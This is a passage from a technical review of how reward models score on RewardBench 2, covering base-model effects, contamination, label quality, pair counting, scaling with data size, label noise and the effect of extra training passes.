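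A domain's score can also fall when the training data underrepresents it. *VERA* (2026) describes a method for adapting judges with general preference data and no specific safety training. The adapted judges beat those from two comparison methods in all five domains other than Safety. On Safety, the 8-billion-parameter judge fell from 81.4% to 50.4%, and the 14-billion-parameter one from 81.1% to 57.3%. The other five domains would each have to rise by 6.2 points to offset the 8-billion-parameter judge's loss in a six-domain average (own calculation). Similar offsetting occurs in *Beyond Rubrics*. Rubric-RM-8B, which builds on Qwen3-8B, averages 55.9 compared with Qwen3-8B's 57.0, but it is 24 points worse on Safety and almost 9 points better on Focus.

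The number of training passes over the same pairs can change category scores while barely changing the average. When Malik and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on the Tulu mix for two passes instead of one, the average rose from 63.4 to 63.7. Focus rose by 12.8 points and Ties by 14.9, while Safety fell by 9.6 and the other three domains fell by 4 to 6. These are single runs, so chance may explain part of the shift.

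The column headings in the paper's table on the number of passes are wrong. The figures match the paper's other tables only if the columns are in the order Factuality, Precise Instruction Following, Math, Focus, Safety, Ties. Under the printed headings, the gain on Focus looks like a gain in instruction following.

### What the base model contributes

Math scores depend more on the base model than on the preference data. Trained on both mixes, the reward model from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 on Math, compared with 61.7 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 69.9 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Malik and colleagues note that Qwen's language models are strong at math. But with the Tulu mix alone, the best Qwen model led the smaller Llama by only 0.6 points.

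The *Skywork-Reward-V2* models allow a cleaner comparison because the seven regular ones were trained on the same 26 million pairs. Among the smallest, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters scored 71.6 on Math, while Llama 3.2 with 1 billion scored 59.6. At 8 billion parameters, the scores were nearly equal, at 77.0 for Qwen and 77.6 for Llama. Qwen's advantage on Math therefore matters most in small models.

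Model size matters much more in some domains than in others. From the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to the 8-billion-parameter version, the Math score rose by only 5 points, while Factuality rose by 22 and Ties by 39. A plausible reason is that spotting a false statement, or recognizing all the correct answers to a question, requires factual knowledge, and small models store less of it.

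The base model's stage of training also affects the score. Reward models trained on both mixes averaged 64.9 when they started from raw Llama 3.1 8B and 68.2 when they started from Ai2's supervised fine-tune of it. Two further stages of Ai2's training, on preference pairs and with reinforcement learning, raised the average only to 68.7. Starting from Meta's own chat version gave 72.8.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) compared base models on the older RewardBench and trained on a different dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference. Supervised fine-tuning raised the overall score from 72.9 to 84.2, mostly through gains in Chat Hard (53.7 to 70.8) and Safety (64.7 to 84.9). Chat had little room to rise from 93.9. The later training stages then lowered the overall score by 3 to 5%, which seems to contradict Malik and colleagues.

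The domains may explain the disagreement. In Malik and colleagues' results, the later stages lowered scores by 3 to 4 points on both Safety and Focus but raised them by 2 to 3 on both Factuality and Ties. The older RewardBench has categories much like Safety and Focus, but none for Factuality or Ties. The same change in a model could therefore lower its overall score on the old benchmark and leave its overall score on the new one unchanged. The difference in training data may matter too.

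Ahrabian and colleagues also found that the best alternative of similar size beat the Llama 3 models by 3 to 14%. Yet half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024 used Llama 3 models as their base. The ten leaderboard models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) all build on Llama 3 or Gemma 2. A weakness shared by many leading models may therefore come from one or two base models and not be common to reward models in general.

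### Score changes without better judgment

A generative judge's category scores depend heavily on how researchers collect its ratings. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* counts a tie as an error, and 20.4% of prompts ended in a tie when GPT-5.4 rated each answer once. Averaging eight ratings per answer cut ties to 4.5% and raised Math from 61.2 to 74.9 and Factuality from 76.4 to 86.7. The model was the same, so the paper describes the gain as "noise control, not new judgment".

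One extra sentence in the judge's prompt can reverse a ranking. With the standard prompt and one rating per answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 on Math by 75.3 to 61.2. After the researchers added a sentence telling the judge to focus on valid reasoning and a correct final answer, GPT-5.4 led by 73.2 to 68.1. With eight ratings per answer, the same sentence lowered Sonnet's Math score from 89.0 to 75.3. Math has only 183 prompts, but a drop of almost 14 points is too large to be explained by the small sample.

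Scalar reward models avoid this kind of noise, but their scores still depend on how the benchmark's builders produced the wrong answers. Factuality mixes planted errors with natural ones, which are harder to catch, in a ratio of about 56 to 44. A reward model that gets 95% of the planted items and 70% of the natural ones right would score 84, as would one that gets 85% and 83% right (own calculation). The second would be much better at catching the mistakes language models really make. Some of the wrong answers are also obvious, such as one to a question about cricket that mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes.

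Reward models also tend to favor answers from their own base model. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had many reward models score them. Because reward models use different scales, the team converted the rewards for each prompt into ranks. They then compared how highly reward models from the Tulu, Llama and Qwen families ranked each language model. This comparison is needed because a high rank alone could mean only that the answers were good. Each family ranked its own answers slightly higher than the other families did. The difference was statistically significant and persisted when the team separated the reward models by training data.

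The effect of a reward model's preference for its own family's style depends on which models wrote a domain's answers. In Precise Instruction Following, the same language model writes all four answers to a prompt, so this preference can't favor any of them. Math is more exposed because three of the eight models that wrote its answers belong to the Qwen family, two of them math specialists. If Qwen models wrote a large share of the correct answers, a reward model from that family would gain points just by preferring Qwen's style. This could account for part of Qwen's advantage on Math, but Malik and colleagues did not test it.

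### When training data overlaps with the test

A reward model can also score higher because its training data included the test prompts. In the best-documented case, the RewardBench team told Liu and colleagues in 2024 that about 5,000 prompts in the Skywork mix might overlap with the older RewardBench. The prompts were in a part of the mix called Magpie Ultra, which Llama 3.1 405B had generated. The team suspected that Llama's own training data had included the benchmark's prompts.

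The team's script searches for shared runs of at least seven tokens. It flagged 5,402 training prompts in the Skywork mix and 15,349 in Preference 700K, a collection used to train many open reward models.

Liu and colleagues removed the flagged Magpie Ultra pairs and retrained both of their reward models. The scores should have dropped if the overlap had inflated them, but the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27-billion-parameter model from 93.8 to 94.3. Liu and colleagues write that every category except Chat improved, but their figures show this only for the smaller model. The larger model improved on Chat and lost 1.5 points on Chat Hard.

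RewardBench 2 provides a second test for contamination because its prompts were new. The cleaned versions score slightly lower on it than the originals, 71.8 against 73.1 for the smaller model and 75.3 against 75.8 for the larger. Contamination should have produced the opposite pattern, in which cleaning lowers the score on the old benchmark but not on the new one. Differences this small may be chance, but there is no sign on either benchmark that the overlap helped.

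One reason may be that the training pairs shared only prompts with the benchmark. Their answers were different, and ArmoRM had ranked them, so a model could not memorize the benchmark's labels from these pairs. Liu and colleagues suspect that the preferences in many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's. An overlap that included the benchmark's own answers would be more serious.

The cleaning was also incomplete, although *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) counts 4,957 removed pairs and calls the new score decontaminated. Liu and colleagues report that 460 RewardBench prompts still matched something in the cleaned data, down from 673. They call the remaining overlap minor and probably harmless, and removing it too barely changed their results.

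RewardBench 2 was better protected against training-data contamination at release, but that protection weakens with time. Its previously unreleased chatbot queries became public with the benchmark, and its Safety prompts come from a dataset that was already public in 2024. A high score from a reward model with undisclosed training data therefore warrants more caution now than in 2025.

### How sound are the labels?

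When a strong reward model misses an item, the label may be wrong. In one check of the older RewardBench, new annotators agreed with the label on 49 of 50 items that the top models missed most often. This is reassuring, because wrong labels should be most common among such items. But the sample is small, so the true share of wrong labels among these often-missed items could still be about 10% (own calculation).

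No outside team seems to have published a similar audit of RewardBench 2, or an audit of RewardBench that contradicts this check. The highest score in each domain gives a rough upper limit on its share of wrong labels, because a good reward model should lose points on them. If the highest score is 99%, for example, at most about 1% of the labels should be wrong. By this reasoning, wrong labels should make up no more than about 1% of Focus, 3% of Safety, 10% of Math and 11% of Factuality (own calculation). The limit for Precise Instruction Following is 32%, too loose to be useful, but a program tests the constraint in that domain.

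The reasoning fails if the reward model makes the same mistakes as the labeler. This is a concern for Factuality, where GPT-4o supplied the first labels and also labeled the whole Tulu mix. Some of the 11-point advantage that the Tulu mix gives on Factuality could be agreement with GPT-4o rather than with the facts. The second check by Claude 3.7 Sonnet limits the problem but doesn't remove it, since both models can make the same factual error. People only spot-checked this domain, so it most needs an independent audit.

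## How are preference pairs counted, and how fast does accuracy rise on similar data?

The Skywork mix has less than a third as many pairs as the Tulu mix but gave slightly better average scores, so a bigger dataset isn't always better. To isolate the effect of size, researchers add pairs of the same kind and measure accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source (an in-distribution test). They first have to decide what counts as one pair, because different definitions can change a dataset's count by a factor of ten or more.

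### What counts as one pair?

A base preference pair is an original labeled comparison, before anyone makes altered copies, breaks rankings into pairs or goes through the data a second time. Breaking rankings into pairs can greatly increase the count. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 training prompts. Those rankings yield roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, depending on their lengths (own calculation).

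Many of these pairs repeat information. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, the pair of A and C adds no new judgment. Eight comparisons between neighbors fix a ranking of nine answers, and the other 28 pairs follow from them. Each answer also appears in eight pairs. This overlap explains why the InstructGPT reward model overfitted on shuffled pairs. Its final training batches each had 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs. For ranked data, the number of prompts and answers per prompt is more informative than the number of pairs.

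Copies also raise the count. A developer can double a dataset by adding each pair again with the answers in reverse order. This changes nothing for a scalar reward model, because the loss depends on the difference in reward, which is the same in either order. It can help a generative judge, which may favor the first answer, but it adds no human judgment. Rewording a prompt and reusing its label adds none either, nor does a second pass over the data. The InstructGPT reward model quickly overfitted with more than one pass, and Bai and colleagues stopped after one to limit overfitting.

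Having several people label the same pair makes its label more accurate but doesn't add a new pair to the data. When OpenAI researchers collected comparisons of summaries in 2020, single labelers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three labelers agreed 77% of the time. The team still usually collected only one label per pair, and a rough calculation supports that choice. When preferences are close to 50:50, random errors at a rate *e* reduce the information in a label to about (1 − 2*e*)² of its full value. If single labels are right 85% of the time, each keeps 49% of its value. A majority vote of three is then right 94% of the time and keeps 77%. Three labels on one pair are therefore worth only about as much as 1.6 labels on separate pairs (own calculation).

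Pairs can also be related without coming from the same ranking. The main helpfulness dataset of Bai and colleagues has 96,000 comparisons from only about 24,000 conversations, typically four per conversation. Roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of all the team's data. A reward model can learn those workers' habits well without learning much about anyone else's, and an in-distribution test won't reveal this because the same workers labeled the test pairs.

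### How much are related pairs worth?

Survey statisticians have a formula for observations that come in clusters. With *m* pairs per prompt and a correlation of *r* between any two of them, the effective sample size per prompt is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

When *r* = 0, every pair counts as independent evidence, and when *r* = 1, all the pairs from one prompt together count as one. If *r* is 0.2, the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers count as 36 / (1 + 35 × 0.2) = 4.5 independent pairs, and the 6 pairs from a ranking of four answers count as 3. The longer ranking has six times as many pairs but provides only 1.5 times as much evidence. Pairs from one prompt can't count as more than 5 independent pairs, however many there are. On this assumption, 36,000 pairs from 1,000 rankings of nine answers provide as much evidence as 4,500 pairs from separate prompts (own calculation).

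The formula is exact for estimating an average from equally correlated observations. Training a neural network is a different task from estimating an average, and preference pairs are not equally correlated, since two pairs that share an answer are more alike than two that don't. The value of 0.2 is also only an illustration. Still, the formula shows how far the raw count can exceed the real amount of evidence.

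Equal numbers of preference pairs can produce different accuracy, even when the pairs are unrelated. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), researchers trained a separate linear head on a frozen Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of four datasets, using 10,000 pairs from each. They tested every head on UltraFeedback, a dataset with answers and preferences from language models. The heads differed in accuracy, partly because of the size of the reward margins and partly because of connectivity, which is roughly how well the training pairs cover the comparisons that matter in the test.

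Shen and colleagues tested whether reward models learn more from pairs with very different answers than from pairs with similar ones. They compared random training sets with equally large sets of pairs with dissimilar answers. The dissimilar pairs often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference for models with a billion or more. They measured similarity with a small text-embedding model, which may miss differences that a larger reward model can use.

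### What does a fair scaling experiment look like?

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) built 300 pairs for each of 1,000 prompts, using each answer in only one pair. Their largest training set therefore has 300,000 pairs. The smaller sets take prompts from the start of the same fixed list, so each set contains all the smaller ones.

Because the number of pairs per prompt stays at 300, the effective sample size is a constant fraction of the raw count and doubles with it. Adding more pairs to the same prompts instead would have brought less new evidence with each doubling, and the curve would have flattened for that reason alone.

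With nested subsets like these, the larger training sizes include any unusually good data that a smaller size gets. Fresh subsets, drawn separately for each run, show how much the selection of data matters. Either design is sound if the researchers say which one they used. They should also split training and test data by prompt, since having pairs from the same prompt in both would make the test too easy.

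The number of weight updates is harder to control. Aouad and colleagues made one pass over the data in batches of 600 pairs, so the model with the least data got one update and the model with the most got 500 (own calculation). Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer training rather than more varied data. Repeating the small set 500 times would equalize the updates but probably cause severe overfitting. A reasonable compromise is to train at each size until accuracy on a validation set stops rising, and to report the number of both base pairs and updates.

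The learning rate needs the same care. Aouad and colleagues chose theirs in pilot runs with 75,000 pairs, or 125 updates, and used it at every dataset size. A rate that works well over 125 updates may be much too low for a single update. Retuning it at each size would make the comparison fairer to small datasets.

Each dataset size needs several training seeds, because doubling the data often adds only about a point of accuracy, and variation between seeds could produce or hide a gain that small. The OpenAI summarization team tried between 3 and 10 seeds for its reward models and kept the one that did best on validation data. This gives a good model, but reporting only the best run doesn't show how much accuracy varies between seeds.

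### In-distribution curves from 2020 to 2024

The best-known curves come from old models, and none of the experiments meets all these conditions. The table lists the gains in percentage points of pairwise accuracy.

| Source | Training pairs | Largest amount | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization team, 2020 | Human comparisons of summaries | 64,000 | About 1.1 |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Human comparisons of helpfulness | About 91,000 | About 1.0 |
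| Shen and colleagues, 2024 | SafeRLHF, about safety | About 30,000 | 2.4 to 4.7 |

The summarization experiment trained reward models of seven sizes on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of parameters raised accuracy by about 1.8 points, while doubling the data raised it by just over 1 point. The eightfold increase in data from the smallest amount to the largest therefore added a little over 3 points.

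Bai and colleagues summarized their helpfulness results in a formula:

$$A \approx 72 + 1.5 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000} + 0.7 \log\frac{P}{100\text{ billion}}$$

Here *A* is the accuracy in percent, *D* is the number of training pairs and *P* is the number of parameters. The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but elsewhere it gives log(64) as about 4.2, which is correct only for the natural logarithm. Doubling the number of pairs from 40,000 to 80,000 therefore adds 1.5 × 0.693 = 1.04 percentage points. With a base-10 logarithm, the gain would be 0.45 points.

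For the team's largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the formula gives these values (own calculation):

| Training pairs | Accuracy | Extra pairs needed for one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 68.4% | 9,500 |
| 20,000 | 69.5% | 19,000 |
| 40,000 | 70.5% | 38,000 |
| 80,000 | 71.5% | 76,000 |

Each additional percentage point of accuracy requires nearly twice as much data. If the formula held that far beyond the data it's based on, reaching 80% would take about 22 million pairs. It can't hold indefinitely, because it would eventually predict accuracy above 100%.

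In this formula, doubling the number of parameters adds 0.5 points, about half as much as doubling the data. The summarization result was the reverse, so these results don't support a general rule about whether to spend money on labels or on a larger model.

Bai and colleagues trained each model once, for a single pass at a fixed learning rate, and measured its accuracy along the way instead of training a separate model for each amount of data. This makes the points on a curve easy to compare, but a model tuned for 10,000 pairs might have been more accurate than one measured after its first 10,000.

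The formula also failed when the team trained on a second dataset, the OpenAI summarization comparisons. The curves changed abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, and no simple formula fitted them. The team suggests this may be because a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries. Even on the team's own conversations, the trends were more regular for helpfulness or harmlessness alone than for the two mixed together.

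Shen and colleagues compared four public datasets with between 30,000 and 200,000 examples, using four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. SafeRLHF had the highest average accuracy gain per doubling of the data for every model. The 7-billion-parameter models gained less from a doubling than the smaller ones on all four datasets.

Shen and colleagues also measured how much of each dataset a model needed to reach 95% of its final accuracy. Models needed at least half of SafeRLHF, but only 10 to 25% of HH-RLHF, the public version of Bai and colleagues' data. Shen and colleagues conclude that SafeRLHF contains little redundancy. SafeRLHF's small size can't be the whole explanation, because another dataset of about the same size saturated sooner.

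The HH-RLHF result is consistent with accuracy rising one point per doubling of the data, so it does not mean that most of the data were useless. According to Bai and colleagues' formula, training on a tenth of the data lowers accuracy by 3.5 points. A model that would have scored 72% with all the data then scores 68.5%, which is 95% of its full-data accuracy (own calculation). Whether the extra 3.5 points justify collecting ten times as many labels depends on the application.

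Shen and colleagues cite Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2, in which accuracy was still improving at 2.9 million examples, more than five doublings beyond the largest summarization run. All these gains are on similar data, however, and Shen and colleagues found that adding pairs often did not raise scores on RewardBench.

### Newer evidence from 2025 and 2026

Two newer experiments also show gains from more data, though neither measures pairwise accuracy. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) predicted individual people's preferences and measured performance with ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On PRISM, a dataset that records who gave each preference, ROC AUC rose with more training data and with larger models.

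Their method first learns a few basic reward functions from many users' pairs. For a new user, it then only has to estimate how much weight that person gives to each function. In a simulation with language models playing the users, five answers from a new user were enough for it to beat a standard reward model. Counting only those five would be misleading, because the method also needed the other users' pairs to learn the reward functions.

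Aouad and colleagues covered a much wider range, from 600 to 300,000 pairs. They replaced human labelers with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its preferences. For each trained model, they ran best-of-N sampling on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any N up to 8,192.

The best results grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation among ten training sizes, compared with 57% for a straight line. But a plain logarithm, in which every doubling helps equally, explained 99.0%. The two curves are hard to tell apart because even under the square-root version, the doubling from 600 to 1,200 pairs helps only about a third more than the one from 150,000 to 300,000 (own calculation). The square-root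 version fits significantly better for the 4-billion-parameter model, while the plain logarithm fits slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels.

The mathematical argument for the square-root version starts from the fact that *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers. Even someone who knew the exact quality of every answer could do no better than choose the best one. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2,000 answers is on average at most 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 2 million at most 5.4 (own calculation). A thousand times as many comparisons therefore raises this limit by only 38%. Real gold rewards did not exactly follow a bell curve in the four prompts the team examined, so the good fit does not require that assumption to be strictly true.

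### Why do the gains shrink?

Reward models learn common patterns first. Suppose a pattern decides one pair in ten, and a model needs 20 examples to learn it. It will have seen enough after 200 pairs, and its accuracy will rise by 5 points, since it previously guessed half of those pairs correctly. A pattern that decides one pair in a thousand takes 20,000 pairs to learn and adds only 0.05 points (own calculation). Real learning is less regular, but many patterns of decreasing frequency would produce curves much like the observed ones.

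The remaining pairs may also be harder. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy was lower on pairs in which both answers had high rewards. They give as possible reasons that good answers may be harder to tell apart, that the training data contains few of them, and that their rewards lie close together. More pairs of the same kind would ease the shortage of good answers only slowly, because most of the new pairs would again contain ordinary ones.

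A language model has learned much of what it needs, including something about grammar, facts and politeness, before training on any preference pairs. The first few thousand pairs mainly have to connect this knowledge to the reward. Bai and colleagues also trained their models on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before using any crowdworker labels. Larger models gained less in Shen and colleagues' experiments, which fits the explanation that much of the knowledge comes from earlier training. It also fits a simpler explanation, that larger models start closer to the highest achievable score.

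Errors in the test labels limit the measured score and shrink every measured improvement, while errors in the training labels increase the number of pairs a model needs to learn the same thing. If training errors increase that number by the same factor at every dataset size, the whole curve shifts to the right and the gain per doubling stays the same. Noisy training labels therefore explain why learning takes so many pairs better than they explain why each additional pair helps less than the last.

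### What happens when training labels are wrong?

Shen and colleagues directly tested the effect of errors in the training labels by flipping some of them. Accuracy changed little until 30 to 40% of the labels were wrong. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each model kept with 30% of the labels flipped.

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
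| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing would still give 71% of that. Keeping 95% means scoring about 67%, a modest loss, but keeping 79% means scoring about 55%, barely better than guessing (own calculation).

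The lowest figure may be partly due to chance. Llama 2 Chat is the same size and kept 92.7% on the same dataset, and Shen and colleagues report no repeated runs. But Meta had already used part of HH-RLHF to train Llama 2 Chat, so the model may have learned many of the right preferences before it was trained on the flipped ones.

Accuracy is robust to flipped labels largely because it rises slowly with more data. With 30% of the labels flipped, each label carries about a sixth of its original information, since (1 − 2 × 0.3)² is 0.16. By Bai and colleagues' formula, cutting the data to a sixth lowers accuracy by only 2.7 points, so a model with 72% accuracy would keep 96% of it (own calculation). Most of the models in the table lost somewhat more than this.

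Confidence falls sooner than accuracy because the preferred answer still wins more often than it loses as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped. With 30% flipped, the 90% preference in the earlier example falls to 66%, and a 60% preference falls to 54%.

With limited data, a model can miss weaker preferences, especially when some labels are flipped. Suppose it effectively takes a majority vote among 100 similar training pairs. If people prefer one answer 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 2% of the time with clean labels and 21% of the time with 30% of labels flipped. If they prefer it 90% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 0.1% of the time in both cases (own calculation). Flipped labels should therefore do the most harm in datasets with many close calls. Predicted probabilities moved toward 50% faster for HH-RLHF, which has many pairs of similar answers, than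 for UltraFeedback, which has fewer.

Lower confidence can look like an improvement. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often its predictions are correct. For Llama 2 Chat trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, this error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of the labels were flipped. The model had probably been overconfident before. But a lower error doesn't mean that the noisy labels were better, because even a useless model that always predicts 50% can have zero calibration error.

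Ordinary labeling errors may do less damage than these random flips. Aouad and colleagues also trained on noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the gold model's true preference, and the reward still grew with more data in much the same way. They drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry model, so most of the errors fell on pairs with nearly equal rewards. Shen and colleagues flipped labels on obvious and close pairs alike. People who read both answers carefully probably make most of their errors on close pairs, while a labeler who clicks at random also mislabels obvious ones.

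## Do more pairs of the same kind raise benchmark scores?

On held-out pairs from the training source, doubling the data usually adds about a point of accuracy. Benchmarks test the extra data harder because their prompts, answers or labels come from a different source (they are out-of-distribution). More pairs may only teach a reward model more about one group of labelers or one family of language models. The evidence looks contradictory, since Shen and colleagues (2024) found that larger training sets often did not raise RewardBench scores, while Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, measured large gains on both RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

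### Why 10,000 pairs can beat 140,000

Shen and colleagues also tested the reward models from their data-size experiments on RewardBench's categories. For Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters, most scores stayed flat as the data grew, and some fell. The choice of dataset mattered more than its size. UltraFeedback gave the best results on Chat at every size, HH-RLHF on Reasoning and SafeRLHF on Safety. The base version of Llama 2 showed the same pattern on Chat and Safety, and SafeRLHF's advantage was larger for the smaller models.

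The paper's most striking result is that 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF in one benchmark category. The paper doesn't name the category, but it is almost certainly Safety. It can't be Reasoning, because HH-RLHF led there at every size. SafeRLHF is entirely about safety, while only part of HH-RLHF is about harmful replies, so this result mostly shows the value of relevant data. The flat curves within each dataset are better evidence on whether more pairs of the same kind help.

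Those curves come from obsolete base models and apparently single runs. Shen and colleagues note that, in their experiments with flipped labels, most of their models were too weak on Chat Hard and Reasoning to show differences clearly. If a base model can't follow a proof, more pairs of chat replies won't help it tell a correct proof from an incorrect one. A stronger base model might have improved more with the same data.

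### A curve with 30 runs at each size

Kaufmann and colleagues used a stronger base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and far fewer pairs. Their dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons of two answers, each labeled by four people. They left out comparisons with texts over 1,024 tokens, leaving 9,846. In each run they set aside 2,000 for testing, picked one of the four labels at random for each of the rest, and dropped ties. About 26% of the labels are ties, so the full training set has about 5,800 pairs (own calculation).

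They then trained on 10% to 100% of this set, with 30 runs at each size and a different split of the data in each run. The standard recipe used the Bradley-Terry loss and three passes over the pairs. The table shows average scores and the pair counts calculated above.

| Share of training set | Pairs | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench | MultiPref test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 33.2 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
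| 20% | 1,200 | 37.7 | 69.1 | 71.9 |
| 40% | 2,300 | 43.4 | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| 60% | 3,500 | 48.6 | 76.3 | 71.2 |
| 80% | 4,600 | 51.6 | 77.4 | 71.0 |
| 100% | 5,800 | 52.6 | 78.4 | 70.9 |

With ten times as many pairs, the score rose by 19.4 points on RewardBench 2 and 13.2 on RewardBench, but accuracy on MultiPref's own test pairs didn't improve. Shen and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with accuracy rising on similar pairs and often stalling on the benchmark.

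The difference in dataset size may partly explain why the benchmark results disagree. The subset of about 10,000 examples that Shen and colleagues consider sufficient is larger than the whole MultiPref training set. Benchmark scores could rise steeply over the first few thousand pairs and then level off. The MultiPref curve also starts at 33.2, which is not far above chance, and even 52.6 is far below the 72.8 that Malik and colleagues reached from the same base model with about 350,000 pairs. The steep gains therefore come from an early stage of learning, and a developer who already has 100,000 pairs shouldn't expect them to continue.

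Scores at the same size also varied by several points between runs, so a curve based on one run per size could easily have looked flat in places.

### More pairs or more training?

This curve has the same weakness as the one from Aouad and colleagues, because the larger sets also got more weight updates. With batches of 64 pairs, the smallest runs made about 27 updates and the largest about 270 (own calculation, assuming training on a single processor).

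Kaufmann and colleagues also report results for two passes, which makes a rough check possible. Three passes over 20% of the data involve as many updates as two passes over 30%, but the latter has half again as many different pairs. The results allow three such comparisons (own calculation):

| Training | Approximate updates | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench | MultiPref test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 passes over 20% | 54 | 37.7 | 69.1 | 71.9 |
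| 2 passes over 30% | 54 | 36.8 | 69.0 | 73.6 |
| 3 passes over 40% | 108 | 43.4 | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| 2 passes over 60% | 108 | 44.7 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 3 passes over 60% | 163 | 48.6 | 76.3 | 71.2 |
| 2 passes over 90% | 163 | 49.9 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

With the same number of updates, the extra pairs changed the RewardBench 2 score by −0.9, +1.3 and +1.3 points, each with a standard error of about 1.3 points. The average change is +0.6 points with a standard error of about 0.8, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 2 points.

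Longer training had a much larger effect than new pairs. With two passes over the data, increasing the number of pairs by half (from 20% to 30% of the data, 40% to 60%, and 60% to 90%) raised the RewardBench 2 score by 5.0 points on average. Adding a third pass over the smaller set instead raised it by 4.4 points, nearly 90% of that gain, without any new data (own calculation). Much of the rise in the benchmark curve therefore probably comes from longer training.

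*RENEW* (2026) offers a loose parallel from research on world models, which predict what will happen next in an environment. With a fixed budget of 10,000 preference labels, it tried to get more information from each query by comparing more candidates at once. This used up the labels in fewer steps, so training made 22 updates with eight candidates, compared with 156 with two. The harm from making fewer updates outweighed the benefit of comparing more candidates.

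On the MultiPref test, new pairs raised accuracy by 1.7, 2.9 and 3.1 points more than repeated pairs did at equal updates, with standard errors of about 0.4. Most of this advantage arose because a third pass over the same pairs lowered accuracy. Two passes over 60% of the data gave 74.3%, and a third pass reduced this to 71.2%. Two passes over 90% of the data, which take as many updates as three passes over 60%, gave 74.3%. A developer who cared only about this test could have stopped after two passes over the 60% without paying for the extra pairs.

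The third pass also explains the flat MultiPref column in the earlier table. With two passes, accuracy rose from 71.8% at the smallest size to 74.2% at the largest, or 0.7 points per doubling, which is close to the older results on similar data. The third pass lowered accuracy by 0.8 points at the smallest size and 3.3 at the largest, which cancelled the gain.

### How far to trust the check

The main uncertainty is the learning rate, which Kaufmann and colleagues lowered steadily over each run after a short warm-up. They don't say whether the two-pass models came from separate runs or were snapshots of the three-pass runs. If the two-pass models came from separate runs, both sides of each comparison had the same learning-rate schedule, and the check was fair.

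If the check used snapshots, the learning rate would still have been about a third of its peak when the two-pass models stopped. Models often improve late in training, when the learning rate is low, so the snapshots would be at a disadvantage and the check would understate the value of new pairs. But the average learning rate up to that point would have been about a third higher than over a full run (own calculation), so the snapshots would have learned more per update, which could bias the check the other way.

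Larger subsets also include more annotators, because Kaufmann and colleagues built the smaller subsets by adding all the comparisons from one annotator, then all those from the next, until they reached the target size. The MultiPref test labels combine the votes of several people, so some of the advantage of new pairs there may come from having more annotators rather than more examples.

The check only covers increases of 50% in the number of pairs, so it does not show that 600 pairs, repeated enough times, are as good as 5,800. Matching the number of updates in the largest runs with a tenth of the data would take 30 passes, which would probably cause severe overfitting. More pairs allow longer training before severe overfitting, even if they add little at a fixed number of updates.

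The fixed number of passes may also disadvantage the smaller sets. On RewardBench 2, three passes scored 1.5 to 4.8 points higher than two at every size, so the smaller sets might have gained from a fourth or fifth pass. Kaufmann and colleagues tuned their settings by hand using RewardBench 2 scores. If they did this mostly on the full set, their curve understates how well small datasets can do.

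### What extra passes teach

Malik and colleagues tested one, two and three passes over much larger datasets. The table shows the RewardBench 2 average, the score on Focus, and the average change in the other five domains from one pass to three. The last column is our own calculation. Each figure comes from a single run.

| Base model and data | Learning rate | Average after 1, 2, 3 passes | Focus after 1, 2, 3 passes | Other domains, 1 to 3 passes |
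|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu mix | 0.000001 | 57.2, 60.1, 60.0 | 54.7, 58.6, 67.3 | +0.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu mix | 0.000003 | 60.0, 63.5, 61.9 | 59.8, 71.3, 69.7 | +0.3 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu mix | 0.00002 | 55.6, 52.9, 49.8 | 57.4, 56.6, 62.2 | −8.0 |
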